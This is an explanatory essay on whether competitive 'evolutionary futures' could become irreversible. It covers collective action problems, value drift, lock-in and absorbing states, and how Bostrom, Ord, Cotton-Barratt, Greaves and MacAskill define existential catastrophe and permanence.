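# Could an Evolutionary Future Be Irreversible? Competition, Value Drift and the Meaning of Permanence in Existential-Risk Estimates

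## What is an evolutionary future?

An evolutionary future is a possible long-run future in which competition between actors (states, firms, individual minds) takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen beforehand. Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, named it in a 2023 paper, *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* The idea belongs to the literature on existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had, by extinction or otherwise. Most of that literature deals with futures in which nobody is left to make choices, or in which someone powerful, such as a dictator or a machine with the wrong goals, makes bad ones. Assadi adds a future in which many capable agents each decide sensibly but together produce an outcome none of them intended. The historical model is the spread of farming, which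 displaced hunting and gathering regardless of what people thought of the life it brought, because farmers could feed more people per acre and so win fights over land.

Evolution can act on practices, institutions and kinds of mind as well as genes. Any of these can spread because it outcompetes its rivals, even if nobody wants it to.

### Whose choice, and when

Under Assadi's test, the world must be "persistently and significantly different" from what it would have been if the dominant actors, before the competition began, had been able to choose its course. The test uses preferences from before the competition because competition can change what people want. In a 2023 podcast interview about the paper, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, the host gives the example of people who modify themselves to love work because work pays. Afterwards, they would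 say they had chosen well. Assadi expects this to be common, since many arrangements work better when the participants like them. Hardly any future would therefore count as evolutionary if its own inhabitants were the judges.

The test is morally neutral, so an evolutionary future could be pleasant and a deliberately chosen one could be horrible. Assadi also excludes two kinds of case that might seem to fit. The first is a bargain in which several powers settle on a world that is nobody's first preference. This is still a choice, because any result the dominant actors could have agreed to counts as one. The second is competition that someone set up for a purpose, as when firms compete for customers or politicians for votes under rules that people wrote to get the benefits of competition.

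The definition has several weaknesses. "Almost no one" and "the dominant actors" are different groups, so if a small ruling class would have picked the outcome and a billion subjects would not, the test treats the future as chosen. Competition could also happen to produce exactly what people would have picked. Read literally, the definition excludes that case, but Assadi said in the interview that the real focus is on whether anyone has the power to choose. To choose a future, people would also have to foresee the distant effects of what they do, and Assadi sets aside whether they ever could. Finally, the definition doesn't specify how long "persistently" is. A bad century followed by recovery presumably would not qualify, but ten thousand bad years might.

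### Collective action problems and equilibria

All this stems from what economists call a collective action problem, in which the person who acts gets the benefit while a whole group bears much of the harm. The example in the interview is a shared pasture. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hundred herders share it, and that an extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 20 worth of damage to the grass. Split equally, the damage is 0.2 per herder, so a herder who adds a cow comes out 9.8 ahead, whatever the others do. So everyone adds one. Each herder then gains 10 from the cow but loses 20 through the damaged grass, and ends up 10 worse off than if nobody had added one.

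That bad outcome is also an equilibrium, because no herder can do better by changing course alone. A herder who sells the extra cow gives up 10 and saves 0.2. The equilibrium is suboptimal, since a better pattern of behaviour exists, and it can hold even though every herder understands the arithmetic and dislikes the result. A change in the payoffs would end it. If a warden fines each extra cow 10, restraint becomes the better choice for every herder, and the warden rarely has to impose the fine.

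On the scale of the planet, the warden would be a world government. Assadi thinks this is one of three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future; the others are strong coordination among many powers and a defensive advantage so great that a group can ignore its competitors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses a more general term, "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world government would qualify, as would a sufficiently powerful machine or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else.

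Collective action problems are so common that one could describe most extinction risks as products of uncontrolled competition. States fail to disarm, or to prepare for pandemics, for much the same reason that the herders overgraze. Assadi reserves the term "evolutionary future" for a world in which those disasters do not happen and competition continues.

### Two routes

Assadi describes two ways of arriving at an evolutionary future. In one, competition settles into a stable equilibrium that lasts. Earlier equilibria ended when new technology changed which practices were advantageous, as when farming civilisations displaced foragers and industry then transformed the farming civilisations. If technological progress one day runs out, no further revolution will upset the equilibrium, and whatever practices are advantageous at that point may stay dominant indefinitely. The actors themselves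 need not change and, like the herders, may dislike their world throughout.

The other route is value drift, a change in what the dominant actors want that nobody decided on. Competition favours some wants over others, so the dominant actors come to want different things over many generations, or over many rounds of copying and editing if the competitors are software. If an opportunity to stop competing arrives later, the actors of that time can take it and choose a future, but competition will already have determined which actors get to choose. On the pasture, herders with a passion for enormous herds might have bought out everyone else before the warden arrives and asks which rules they would like. They would then choose rules that allow more cows.

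Suboptimal equilibria and value drift bear on permanence in different ways. People in a suboptimal equilibrium may still want something better but be unable to achieve it. After enough value drift, that desire may be gone even if change is possible.

The routes can also combine, as in a scenario of space colonisation that Assadi takes from the economist Robin Hanson. Ships spread out from Earth in every direction. None can travel faster than light, so whoever reaches a region first gets a lasting advantage there. Colonists who spend all their resources on making more colonists outpace those who spend some on anything else. Eventually agents who care mostly about copying themselves hold most of the territory. The values at the frontier have drifted, though perhaps no individual colonist changed their mind. As long as unclaimed space remains, no colonist gains by slowing down alone.

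### Bostrom's two scenarios

The fullest illustrations come from Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which predates Assadi's paper. It challenges the comfortable view that evolution will keep leading to richer forms of life because it has done so until now. Bostrom does not predict either of the scenarios that follow; he claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling them out.

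One scenario concerns "mindless outsourcers". It starts with mind uploading, a hypothetical technique for scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Some people upload themselves and make many copies. Engineers then learn to isolate single mental faculties and connect them to faculties from other minds. Modules that fit a common standard cooperate better and earn more, so standards spread. A competitive upload stops doing its own arithmetic and rents a module for it when needed. It does the same with language, and finally hires an executive module to read its goals and run its affairs. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking lose ground to more efficient rivals. Nothing in this process guarantees that the result is conscious, and Bostrom pictures a rich, intricate society with nobody in it to benefit.

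Bostrom acknowledges that outsourcing would stop early if mental faculties only work well in bundles about the size of a human mind. They might, because a mathematics module has to fit the language module and both have to fit the executive. But the human bundle may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot swap parts or send each other large amounts of data. Bostrom sees no compelling reason to expect it to survive once those limits are gone.

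In the all-work-and-no-fun world, beings are still conscious, but most of what makes consciousness worth having is gone. People enjoy jokes, love, games, music and friendship for their own sake, and they have these tastes because the tastes once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In the future, the tastes may no longer help. Survival could instead depend on unbroken drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", in which case only the workers who do it would remain.

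Neither world looks much like the present, in which incomes have risen for two centuries and people have time for hobbies. Bostrom argues that the present is out of equilibrium. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and people take years to mature, so the economy has outgrown the population. Uploads could copy themselves almost at once. Their numbers might double in days, faster than any economy could grow, and unless someone limited the copying, average income would fall until it could barely pay for another copy. Play and art would then survive only if they were useful. They might be useful as signals, in the way a peacock's tail advertises good health. Bostrom gives two reasons to doubt this, though neither rules it out. Much display of this kind serves to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying do not need, and an auditor could assess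 a mind by inspecting it directly, which would use fewer resources than having it write poems.

Those who still care about play and experience, whom Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, can go extinct if they lose the competition. They can also survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because of what they could have done with the resources that went elsewhere. But the prospects of recovery surely depend on whether a few such agents are still around.

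The scenarios do not fit neatly into Assadi's two routes. Bostrom does not say whether the workers in the world of drudgery hate it, which would make it a suboptimal equilibrium, or have come to love it, which would make it a case of value drift. Among the outsourcers, there may be nobody left who wants anything in the ordinary sense.

### Where the idea came from

Hanson's model of the colonisation race dates from 1998, and Bostrom, who drew on it, was circulating a draft of the evolution paper by 2001. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander took the name of a demon from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and applied it to "multipolar traps", competitions in which everyone can get ahead by sacrificing some value that the competition does not reward. His examples range from arms races to the rise of agriculture. An entry on the idea at the Alignment Forum, a website for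 research on AI safety, gives the smaller example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications while the total funding stays the same. Any scientist who refuses to take part soon loses the job to someone who will. The reluctant scientists therefore disappear from the profession, whereas the herders on the pasture stay where they are and respond to incentives.

Assadi traces the term "value erosion" to *AI Governance* (2020) by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. It means the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential through competitive pressure. Dafoe later discussed the mechanism on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation: once one group adopts something advantageous, the others must adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

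An evolutionary future therefore counts as value erosion only if it falls drastically short of what was possible and does so permanently. Assadi finds the first condition plausible because competitive success and goodness are different properties, and it would be odd if they matched perfectly. If the best futures are many times better than merely good ones, a great deal of value would be lost even if the two matched loosely. How much is uncertain, and Assadi guessed in the interview that an evolutionary future would probably be better than nothing.

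### The question of escape

Late in the Hear This Idea interview, the discussion turned to permanence. The host supposed that humanity slides into an evolutionary future over the next few centuries, but that someone then finds a way out and things are great again in the long run. Assadi gave two reasons why that might not happen, which correspond to the two routes. First, people's preferences may have changed so that they like the new state of affairs and don't want to reverse it. Second, the largest social changes of the past came with changes in the mode of production, and there may be only a limited number of those to come.

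The host replied that the chance of getting stuck in such a future is a further question beyond the chance of falling into one, and Assadi agreed. Readers can calculate the paper's lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future by multiplying the probabilities that each of the three preventing conditions is absent, given the absence of the ones before it. Assadi now said that anyone who wants to do that multiplication "should stipulate that it's irreversible".

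That is a larger amendment than it sounds, because the factors in the product don't specify a time period. "No world government" might mean none in the next few centuries. If so, the product doesn't account for whether the world later escapes. If it means none ever, the product already includes some of the permanence that Assadi wants to stipulate.

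## When does an evolutionary future count as locked in?

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote with Assadi, counts it as an existential catastrophe if evolutionary processes "irrevocably erode away everything of value". But some parts of an evolutionary future could be irrevocable while others were not. The competition might never end, the practices it produces might become fixed, the dominant actors might acquire values that they never give up, or the competitors might use up resources that nobody can get back. A feature of the world is locked in if it is very likely to persist for as long as civilisation lasts, so each of these would be a lock-in, though not necessarily of anything that matters.

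### Four things that can get stuck

The process is locked in if nobody can ever stop the competition. Hanson's colonisation race might be an example. A government on Earth could ban further racing, but it could not recall a ship that left a thousand years earlier at close to the speed of light. No police could catch up until the ship stopped, and by then its crew might have sent out ships of their own.

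The outcome is locked in if a fixed set of practices stays dominant. If sixteen-hour working days gave a country a small advantage today, some new technology would probably change which practices are advantageous before long hours had spread everywhere. Assadi thinks selection seems so weak in the modern world partly because one level of technology gives way to the next before the practices that suit it can take over. After technological maturity, when almost nothing useful is left to invent, long hours would have enough time to spread everywhere.

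Values are stuck if the dominant actors want something that they and their successors will keep wanting. In a mild example from Bostrom, if technology and social organisation somehow froze as they are today, people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive aversion to birth control, and culture might produce the same change faster than genes. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, have averaged nine children per woman. If people like them came to fill the world, they would presumably see nothing to correct.

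Lock-in is simpler to judge for resources, because using them up is permanent. Bostrom compares agents who care only about multiplying to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter. If colonists burn a star system's fuel to launch more ships, they can't get it back by changing their values later. But if they have claimed the system without using it, control can still pass to someone else.

### How they come apart

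A faction that loves work might win the competition, set up a world government and forbid further competition. That would end the process but leave its effect on values in place. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of a book by MacAskill, distinguishes two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world and prevent any deviation, as the work-loving faction does. Alternatively, decentralised competition in a stable environment could continue until the fittest values were the most common. Those values would stay fixed because the competition continued, and might drift if it stopped. Hanson also guesses that values would converge much faster if a central power regulated competition than if nobody did. If so, people who end the process to keep the future open might cause values to become locked in sooner.

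Values might instead drift forever. This could happen if competitors kept moving into new conditions that rewarded different values, and if they could not or did not bother to make successors with exactly the same values as their own. An actor who insists on faithful copies has to check each one, and a less careful rival may spread faster in the meantime. No practice or set of values would then last, and only the lack of anyone in charge would be permanent.

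Agents with thoroughly humane values might also end the competition but have few resources left to act on those values.

### How can a changing world be locked in?

The world of endless drift is a puzzle, since "locked in" suggests something immobile. The mathematics of random processes offers a way out. Call a complete description of the world at one time, including who holds power, what they want and what they own, a state. A fixed point is a state that the world never leaves once it gets there. An absorbing set is a group of states with the same property: the world can move around inside the group but never out of it. If $X_t$ is the state of the world in century $t$ and $A$ is the set, then

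$$P(X_{t+1} \in A \mid X_t \in A) = 1.$$

In words, the difference looks like this:

```
FIXED POINT
open world --> drudgery --> drudgery --> drudgery --> ...

ABSORBING SET
open world --> [ boom --> war --> ruin --> recovery --> boom --> ... ]
               (no arrow leads out of the brackets)
```

Suppose that in each century the world inside the brackets has an even chance of moving on to the next stage. Each stage then lasts two centuries on average. The inhabitants would see upheaval throughout their history and might reasonably conclude that nothing lasts, yet their chance of ever leaving the brackets is zero. In real life, nobody could show that the chance is exactly zero, so in practice lock-in requires only that leaving be very unlikely (how unlikely is a separate question).

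Bostrom already describes the danger in these terms, as a "region of state space where the qualities we value are extinct or marginalized". Forethought's 2026 paper counts civilisation as locked in once it has reached a state that it will almost certainly never leave, or has merely entered that state's basin of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the world will end up in a given state, much as rain that falls anywhere in a valley ends up in the same river. The world could therefore be locked in long before it looked bad. For example, the launch of the first colony ships could lock in the outcome without immediately changing life on Earth.

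One can make any set of states absorbing by enlarging it enough, since the world will never leave the set of all possible states. The boundary therefore has to follow something people care about. For an evolutionary future, the natural choice is to include every state from which nobody will ever get to choose a much better future.

### MacAskill on persistence

MacAskill faces the same difficulty in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether anything people do now, other than preventing extinction, can predictably affect the very long run. To answer the view that all such effects eventually "wash out", he looks for effects that meet three conditions. They must be path-dependent, meaning they could easily not have happened if history had gone differently. They must be extremely persistent, which he takes to mean they can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction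 of civilisation's lifetime. And they must change how good one should expect even the distant future to be.

MacAskill finds lock-in hard to define. If it means a state that society cannot escape, it leaves out rulers who could change course but won't, and he regards those as some of the central cases. If it means a state that persists with high probability, what counts depends on how finely one describes the state. A loose description includes too many things, while a strict one excludes a society condemned to endless booms and busts. The best definition he knows of comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. This definition allows society to keep changing. His example is whether the United States or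 China becomes the dominant power after the creation of superintelligence. The winner's form of government might later change dramatically, but which country won could still affect how good the far future is. Because there is no sharp line between notable and negligible uncertainty, he concludes that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

He does not think history's turbulence is evidence against lock-in, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot. He expects several of the forces that have kept societies changing, such as the deaths of rulers and the arrival of new technologies, to weaken or stop.

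Persistence can also build on itself. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a world government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure the next forty. Suppose, for illustration, that the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period and that the risk halves each period. Its chance of holding on forever is then about 81 per cent. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent, its chance of surviving fifty periods would be about half of one per cent. But this mechanism needs someone working to stay in place, and uncontrolled competition usually has no one working to preserve it. The mechanism therefore better describes how the winners of a competition might entrench their values than how the competition itself would last.

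Oddly, under this definition, values would never become locked in if competition was always going to select them, whatever anyone did. There would never have been any uncertainty to reduce, even though the world would be completely stuck with those values. MacAskill requires path-dependence because he is looking for things that people could still influence. Someone who only wants to know whether an evolutionary future would be permanent can drop that requirement and keep the persistence condition.

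### Do surviving enclaves prevent lock-in?

Whether an evolutionary future is locked in depends partly on which of Bostrom's two senses of being outcompeted applies. If the eudaemonic agents, who still care about play and experience, lose everything and die out, escape requires someone to reinvent what they cared about. If they survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth, there are still people who would choose a better future, so the world may not be locked in.

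Some Andaman Islanders still live by hunting and gathering, but their survival has not returned the rest of the world to foraging. Assadi thinks the sea may have protected the islanders from competition with farmers until ships could reach them.

The conditions that protect an enclave can also limit its growth. In Forethought's 2026 paper, MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that a group could hold a star system against a much richer attacker, partly because of the distances between stars and partly because the defenders could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first settlers could then stay indefinitely. An enclave of eudaemonic agents would be secure, but so would neighbouring fitness-maximisers, and the enclave could grow only if its neighbours sold or gave away territory.

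Bostrom describes a more hopeful possibility, in which the less efficient kind of agent survives a war over resources by forming alliances with agents of the more efficient kind. If advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to a coalition, eudaemonic agents who bargain well may end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed. Bostrom adds that such a coalition would in effect be a singleton. These agents would then be safe because uncontrolled competition had ended, so they could not be an example of an enclave that survives while such competition continues.

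An enclave might also be good enough without regaining dominance, because a small share of a much larger economy can still be large. One per cent of an economy that has grown a thousandfold is ten times the size of the original. Bostrom accepts that agents with no interest in play could be beneficial on balance if they enlarged the total enough. How much this helps depends on one's theory of value. If value rises in proportion to the resources in good hands, and the other 99 per cent produce nothing worthwhile, an enclave with 1 per cent achieves about 1 per cent of what was possible. If there is a low ceiling on how much value the universe can contain, a modest enclave might come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this works only if the other groups are not producing something bad.

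### A tyranny and a temporary government

The Hear This Idea interview briefly discusses a totalitarian regime that everyone knows is bad. Nobody rebels, because the regime punishes anyone who does so alone, and better surveillance would make the punishment more certain. Assadi said one could call such a regime "kind of an evolutionary future" in itself.

Whether that is right depends on the person at the top. A dictator who wants the regime and deliberately keeps the subjects from organising is a dominant actor who has chosen this world, so the regime does not meet Assadi's definition. But suppose that officials would overthrow the dictator for leniency, and that each official punishes disloyalty only from fear of the others. Then nobody has chosen the regime, and it meets the definition. In both cases the subjects want to leave and would do so as soon as they could act together, so the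 regime is locked in only if they never can. This would change if rulers could design subjects who approve of them, a possibility MacAskill raises in his Forethought essay, because those subjects would not want to leave.

In the other case, Assadi imagines a world government that lasts for a million years and then dissolves into competing successor states. A million years is about two hundred times the length of recorded history, and anyone living under that government would surely say that humanity had escaped. But if the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years, the government lasts for only a five-hundredth of the remaining time. Its end would bring a relapse, meaning a return to uncontrolled competition after an escape, which could shape nearly all of the future.

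In the diagram, a long period of world government may be just another stage inside the brackets. It belongs there if such governments always break up, perhaps because internal rivalries grow until they overthrow the constitution. (This is why Bostrom requires a stable singleton to control its own internal evolution as well as have no outside competitors.) It belongs outside if the government uses its million years to change what comes afterwards. For example, it might give every successor state a defensive advantage strong enough to ignore the others, so that rivalry would return but no longer determine how anyone lives.

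Hanson doubts that "forever" is at issue, because a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would still face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Assadi credits Finnveden with a similar point, that the problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet, but sets it aside. If they are right, even the most stable arrangement on Earth would eventually end. That is a reason to judge permanence by the share of civilisation's lifetime a condition lasts, as MacAskill does, rather than requiring it to last forever.

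### A test

An escape ends uncontrolled competition or its results and restores the ability to choose a much better future. It requires someone who can stop the competition and keep it stopped. They must also want a future that is actually much better, not just one they have come to like through competition, and enough resources must remain to build it. An evolutionary future is locked in if these conditions are very unlikely ever to hold at the same time.

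By this test, a future is locked in if its process is permanently stuck, if its values are permanently stuck and rule out wanting anything much better, or if nearly all resources are lost. A stuck outcome doesn't need to be listed separately, because actors who could stop competing, wanted to and had the means would change their practices. If a bad practice never changes, one of the other obstacles must be preventing the change. Practices can also change constantly, as they do in the boom-and-bust world, without bringing anyone closer to a choice.

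An evolutionary future can be locked in even if no single obstacle lasts the whole time. For the first few centuries, people might want to stop competing but have no way to do so. By the time their descendants have a world government, they may no longer want to. The competition would then have been temporary and the values good at first, but at no point would anyone have both wanted a much better future and been able to get it. Someone who assessed each obstacle separately could see that none lasted throughout and wrongly conclude that there must have been a way out.

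## What should "irreversible" mean in a definition of existential catastrophe?

Calling a future locked in when escape is very unlikely leaves open how unlikely escape must be, over what period, and whether a catastrophe needs to be irreversible at all. The best-known definitions are vague on all three points. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) distinguished endurable risks from terminal ones. Victims can recover from endurable risks or learn to cope with them, while terminal risks kill them or leave them "irreversibly crippled". His examples of a terminal outcome for one person include permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. But governments sometimes pardon prisoners, so a life sentence is not irreversible in the way that brain damage is.

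The 2002 wording also measures the damage against the sort of life the victims aspire to. That works badly after value drift, because descendants who have come to love drudgery already have the life they aspire to. Bostrom's later definition, which *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) takes as its starting point, refers to the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction ...". Toby Ord later shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Losing that potential, he writes in *The Precipice* (2020), means "getting locked into a bad set of futures".

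Both definitions therefore depend on what "potential" means. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examines the possible meanings in a survey of the field, and her cases show how much the choice matters for an evolutionary future.

### Return is impossible

Potential might be defined as the value of the best future still possible. Any loss of potential would then be irreversible by definition, since a future that has become impossible presumably stays impossible.

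Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects this reading because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom for atom. Counting only realistic possibilities would abandon impossibility as the test, because whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability.

This reading fits one part of an evolutionary future fairly well. If colonists burn the fuel of a thousand star systems, the best reachable future is worse, barring miraculous fluctuations. The reading does not fit the competition itself or the values it produces. Some conceivable sequence of events always has every actor stop competing on the same day, so on this reading a galaxy of joyless workers with most of its resources intact would have lost almost no potential.

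Greaves also considers defining potential as how well things can be expected to go if humanity follows the best possible course of action. She objects that many feared scenarios are catastrophes because humanity will not follow that course. Evolutionary futures are perhaps the clearest example. The herders on the shared pasture would do best if they all sold their extra cows. If we assume that they will, the pasture keeps its full potential however bare it gets, because the assumption removes the collective action problem that is ruining it.

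### Return never happens

A definition could instead depend on how history turns out. An event would then be an existential catastrophe if it actually caused the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, and a bad condition would be irreversible if the world never got out of it.

Defining "irreversible" as never in fact reversed handles one of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's examples well. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and prevents all rebellion by mass surveillance. Thousands of years later a supervolcano erupts, farming fails for decades and everyone dies. A definition that counted only extinctions would date the catastrophe to the eruption, although most of the damage came with the regime. This definition counts the takeover, because no one ever escaped the regime.

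In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's next example, a takeover leaves humanity a slight chance of escaping. They find it strange either to call this an existential catastrophe or to deny that it is one. Denying it seems wrong because people have the same reasons to avoid this takeover as they have to avoid the others. But if humanity later escapes and recovers, it is odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, because the loss was not permanent.

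Someone who judges by outcomes cannot say whether an event is an existential catastrophe until its outcome is known. Greaves thinks this is a reasonable position. Existential *risk* would still depend on possible future outcomes, so people living through a takeover with a 1 per cent chance of escape could say that it is 99 per cent likely to be an existential catastrophe, but not that it is one. In the Hear This Idea interview, the host raised a case where humanity slides into an evolutionary future and later finds a way out. Judged by its outcome, the slide would turn out never to have been an existential catastrophe, provided that not too much was lost along the way.

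A definition based on outcomes can also count trivial acts as existential catastrophes. Suppose you help someone across a road, the delay affects which people are later born, and one of them founds a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds it a little strange to call your help an existential catastrophe, but thinks the label is perhaps harmless, since nobody could have predicted the result and refusing to help might equally have led to disaster.

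Evolutionary futures may never contain a decisive event. One firm adds a night shift and another copies it, or one colony ship leaves slightly early. Each step might be necessary for what follows, but none looks like a catastrophe. Ord dates slow disasters to the point when we become committed to them. In a passage on climate change quoted in the forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he writes that actions now might "all but lock in" a disaster that arrives much later, in which case the time of the existential catastrophe could be now. "All but" implies that some chance of avoiding the disaster remains.

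### No separate condition

Cotton-Barratt and Ord leave irreversibility out of their definition. They propose that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of all the ways things could go, weighted by their probability. By "value" they mean whatever people care about and want in the world.

Greaves supports the approach with a case she calls the dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch. A totalitarian government takes over the world and, thanks to its technology, will very probably last until humans go extinct. There is a chance of around 1 per cent that someone overthrows it. To put numbers on this, let a free future be worth 100, a captive one 1 and immediate extinction 0, and suppose that before the takeover everyone could count on a free future. The expected value after the takeover is

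$$0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.99.$$

The world has lost about 98 per cent of its expected value, but the best future it could still reach is worth 100, as before. If potential means the value of the best possible future, the takeover destroyed no potential.

Greaves states the general test as an inequality. Leaving out the labels with which she marks the evaluator and the time, it is

$$E[V, p] - E[V, p_C] > \alpha \left( E[V, p] - E[V, p_X] \right).$$

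Here $V$ is the value of a complete possible history of the world, and $p$ is the probabilities that a particular evaluator's evidence supports at a particular time. $E[V, p]$ is the expected value of $V$ under those probabilities. $C$ is the event being assessed, and $p_C$ is the probabilities supposing that $C$ happens. $X$ is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and $p_X$ is the probabilities supposing that $X$ happens. The left side is the expected value that would be lost if $C$ happened. The bracket on the right is the expected loss from extinction, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that loss that an event must exceed to qualify. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for $\alpha$ but considers 50 per cent reasonable too. She accepts a somewhat arbitrary threshold because the concept is vague in the same way.

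For the dictatorship, the left side is 98.01 and the right side, with $\alpha$ at 90 per cent, is 90. The takeover qualifies.

The formula includes extinction because a fraction of value needs a baseline. Greaves equates the value of humanity's future with what would be lost if humanity died out painlessly today. This assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. Some moral views deny that, and she accepts that people who hold them would need a different benchmark.

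Unlike with Greaves's dictatorship, nobody is sure that an evolutionary future would be nearly worthless. If it is worth $v$ without escape, and the chance of escape is $q$, the loss from entering it is $(1 - q)(100 - v)$ on the same scale. The table shows how low the chance of escape has to be for the future to count as an existential catastrophe.

| Worth of the future without escape | With α at 50% | With α at 90% |
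|---|---|---|
| −50 (worse than extinction) | below 67% | below 40% |
| 1 | below 49% | below 9% |
| 30 | below 29% | never |
| 60 | never | never |

A world worth 60 does not qualify even if nobody can ever leave it. A world full of misery can qualify although escape is more likely than not. So irreversibility still matters, but as a quantity to be weighed against how bad the place is. (The arithmetic is generous to late escapes, since it treats every escape as if it recovered the full 100.)

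### When someone does escape

Suppose the dictatorship falls, as it had a 1 per cent chance of doing. Greaves can still say that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, because the label describes what the takeover did to humanity's prospects at the time. The fall of the regime is a separate event, which raised the expected value from 1.99 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, which they define as an event after which there is much more expected value than before. The word "eucatastrophe" comes from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the chance of an existential eucatastrophe "existential hope". The origin of life on Earth may have been an existential eucatastrophe.

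Greaves thinks this pair of labels describes the takeover accurately. Given the evidence at the time, it was worth doing almost anything to prevent it, but its effects turned out to be far less bad than expected.

If the regime finds the escape hatch and closes it, the expected value drops from 1.99 to 1, a loss of about half. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count a large enough loss of this kind as a second existential catastrophe. An evolutionary future might contain several, such as when the ships leave, when the last people who dislike the race die, and when someone burns the fuel that a different society would have needed. Each could destroy most of the value remaining at that point, but the later losses would be small in absolute terms because very little would be left.

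The approach gives a less comfortable result when a bad outcome was already likely. Greaves points out that a nearly certain event cannot change expected value much, since it is close to being the status quo. Suppose that an evolutionary future as bleak as her dictatorship was always 99 per cent likely. The expected value was only about 2.97 beforehand and falls to 1.99 when the bleak future arrives, a loss of one third. With $\alpha$ at either 50 or 90 per cent, the arrival of this nearly worthless and nearly inescapable world is not an existential catastrophe, but avoiding it would be a eucatastrophe.

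The opposite is true under Bostrom's definition, because it compares the world with the best it could have become. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that failing to achieve a eucatastrophe then counts as a catastrophe. Assadi likewise measures value erosion by how far the future falls short of what would ideally have been possible. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about an evolutionary future, including that it will never end, and still disagree about whether its arrival was a catastrophe, because one compares it with what was possible and the other with what was likely.

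### The secret lock-in

In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over and makes life grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. Then everyone finds out. Intuitively, the discovery is terrible news about a catastrophe that had already happened, not a catastrophe itself.

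Whether the inequality gives the same result depends on how one gets from $p$ to $p_C$. The usual method is conditioning, which discards every possible history in which $C$ does not happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Suppose that before the discovery people gave a 90 per cent chance to eventual freedom and 10 per cent to permanent captivity, for an expected value of 90.1. Most histories in which people find convincing evidence of a lock-in do contain one, so conditioning on the discovery lowers the expected value to nearly 1, and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

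Greaves prefers a method called counterfactual imaging, which asks what the discovery would *cause*. It takes the probability of each history without the discovery and moves it to the histories that would have resulted if the discovery had happened. Finding evidence of a lock-in does not create one. The locked-in histories therefore keep their 10 per cent, the expected value stays at 90.1, and the discovery counts as mere news. (Some of the probability ends up on histories in which the evidence is misleading.)

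The remaining case is the takeover. If the resistance has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on the evidence people have, then supposing only that a takeover happens lowers expected value by about 10 per cent, and a takeover that has in fact ruined the future does not meet the definition. One can fix this by supposing that the takeover is permanently locked in, but that puts irreversibility, which the definition had dropped, back into the description of the event.

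Greaves's alternative is to use objective chances instead of evidence. These are the probabilities in a true large-scale theory of how societies work, and they would reflect the regime's technology whether or not anyone knew about it. An existential catastrophe then occurs between two dates if the expected value, calculated with the chances at each date, falls by a large enough fraction. Greaves still leans towards evidence, because biology, psychology and the social sciences each describe the world at a different level, and it isn't clear which theory should supply the chances.

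The case for objective chances seems stronger for evolutionary futures than for dictatorships. Competition can continue without an inner circle keeping secrets, and the last opportunity to stop the colony ships might pass without anyone noticing. The version with two dates compares whole periods, so it can also capture a decline without a dramatic event. For example, 150 steps that each remove 2 per cent of the remaining value leave less than 5 per cent of the original value, although no single step comes close to $\alpha$.

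Definitions based on evidence also have trouble with catastrophes that have already happened. If a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and everyone knew it, then by 2023 the fact is already part of the evidence, and supposing it again changes nothing. Greaves suggests that the takeover was a catastrophe relative to the evidence from before it happened. Assadi similarly judges an evolutionary future by the preferences that came before the competition. The values in $V$ also need to come from before the outcome, because if descendants who loved the outcome supplied them, the calculation would show no loss.

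### Permanent losses and reversible conditions

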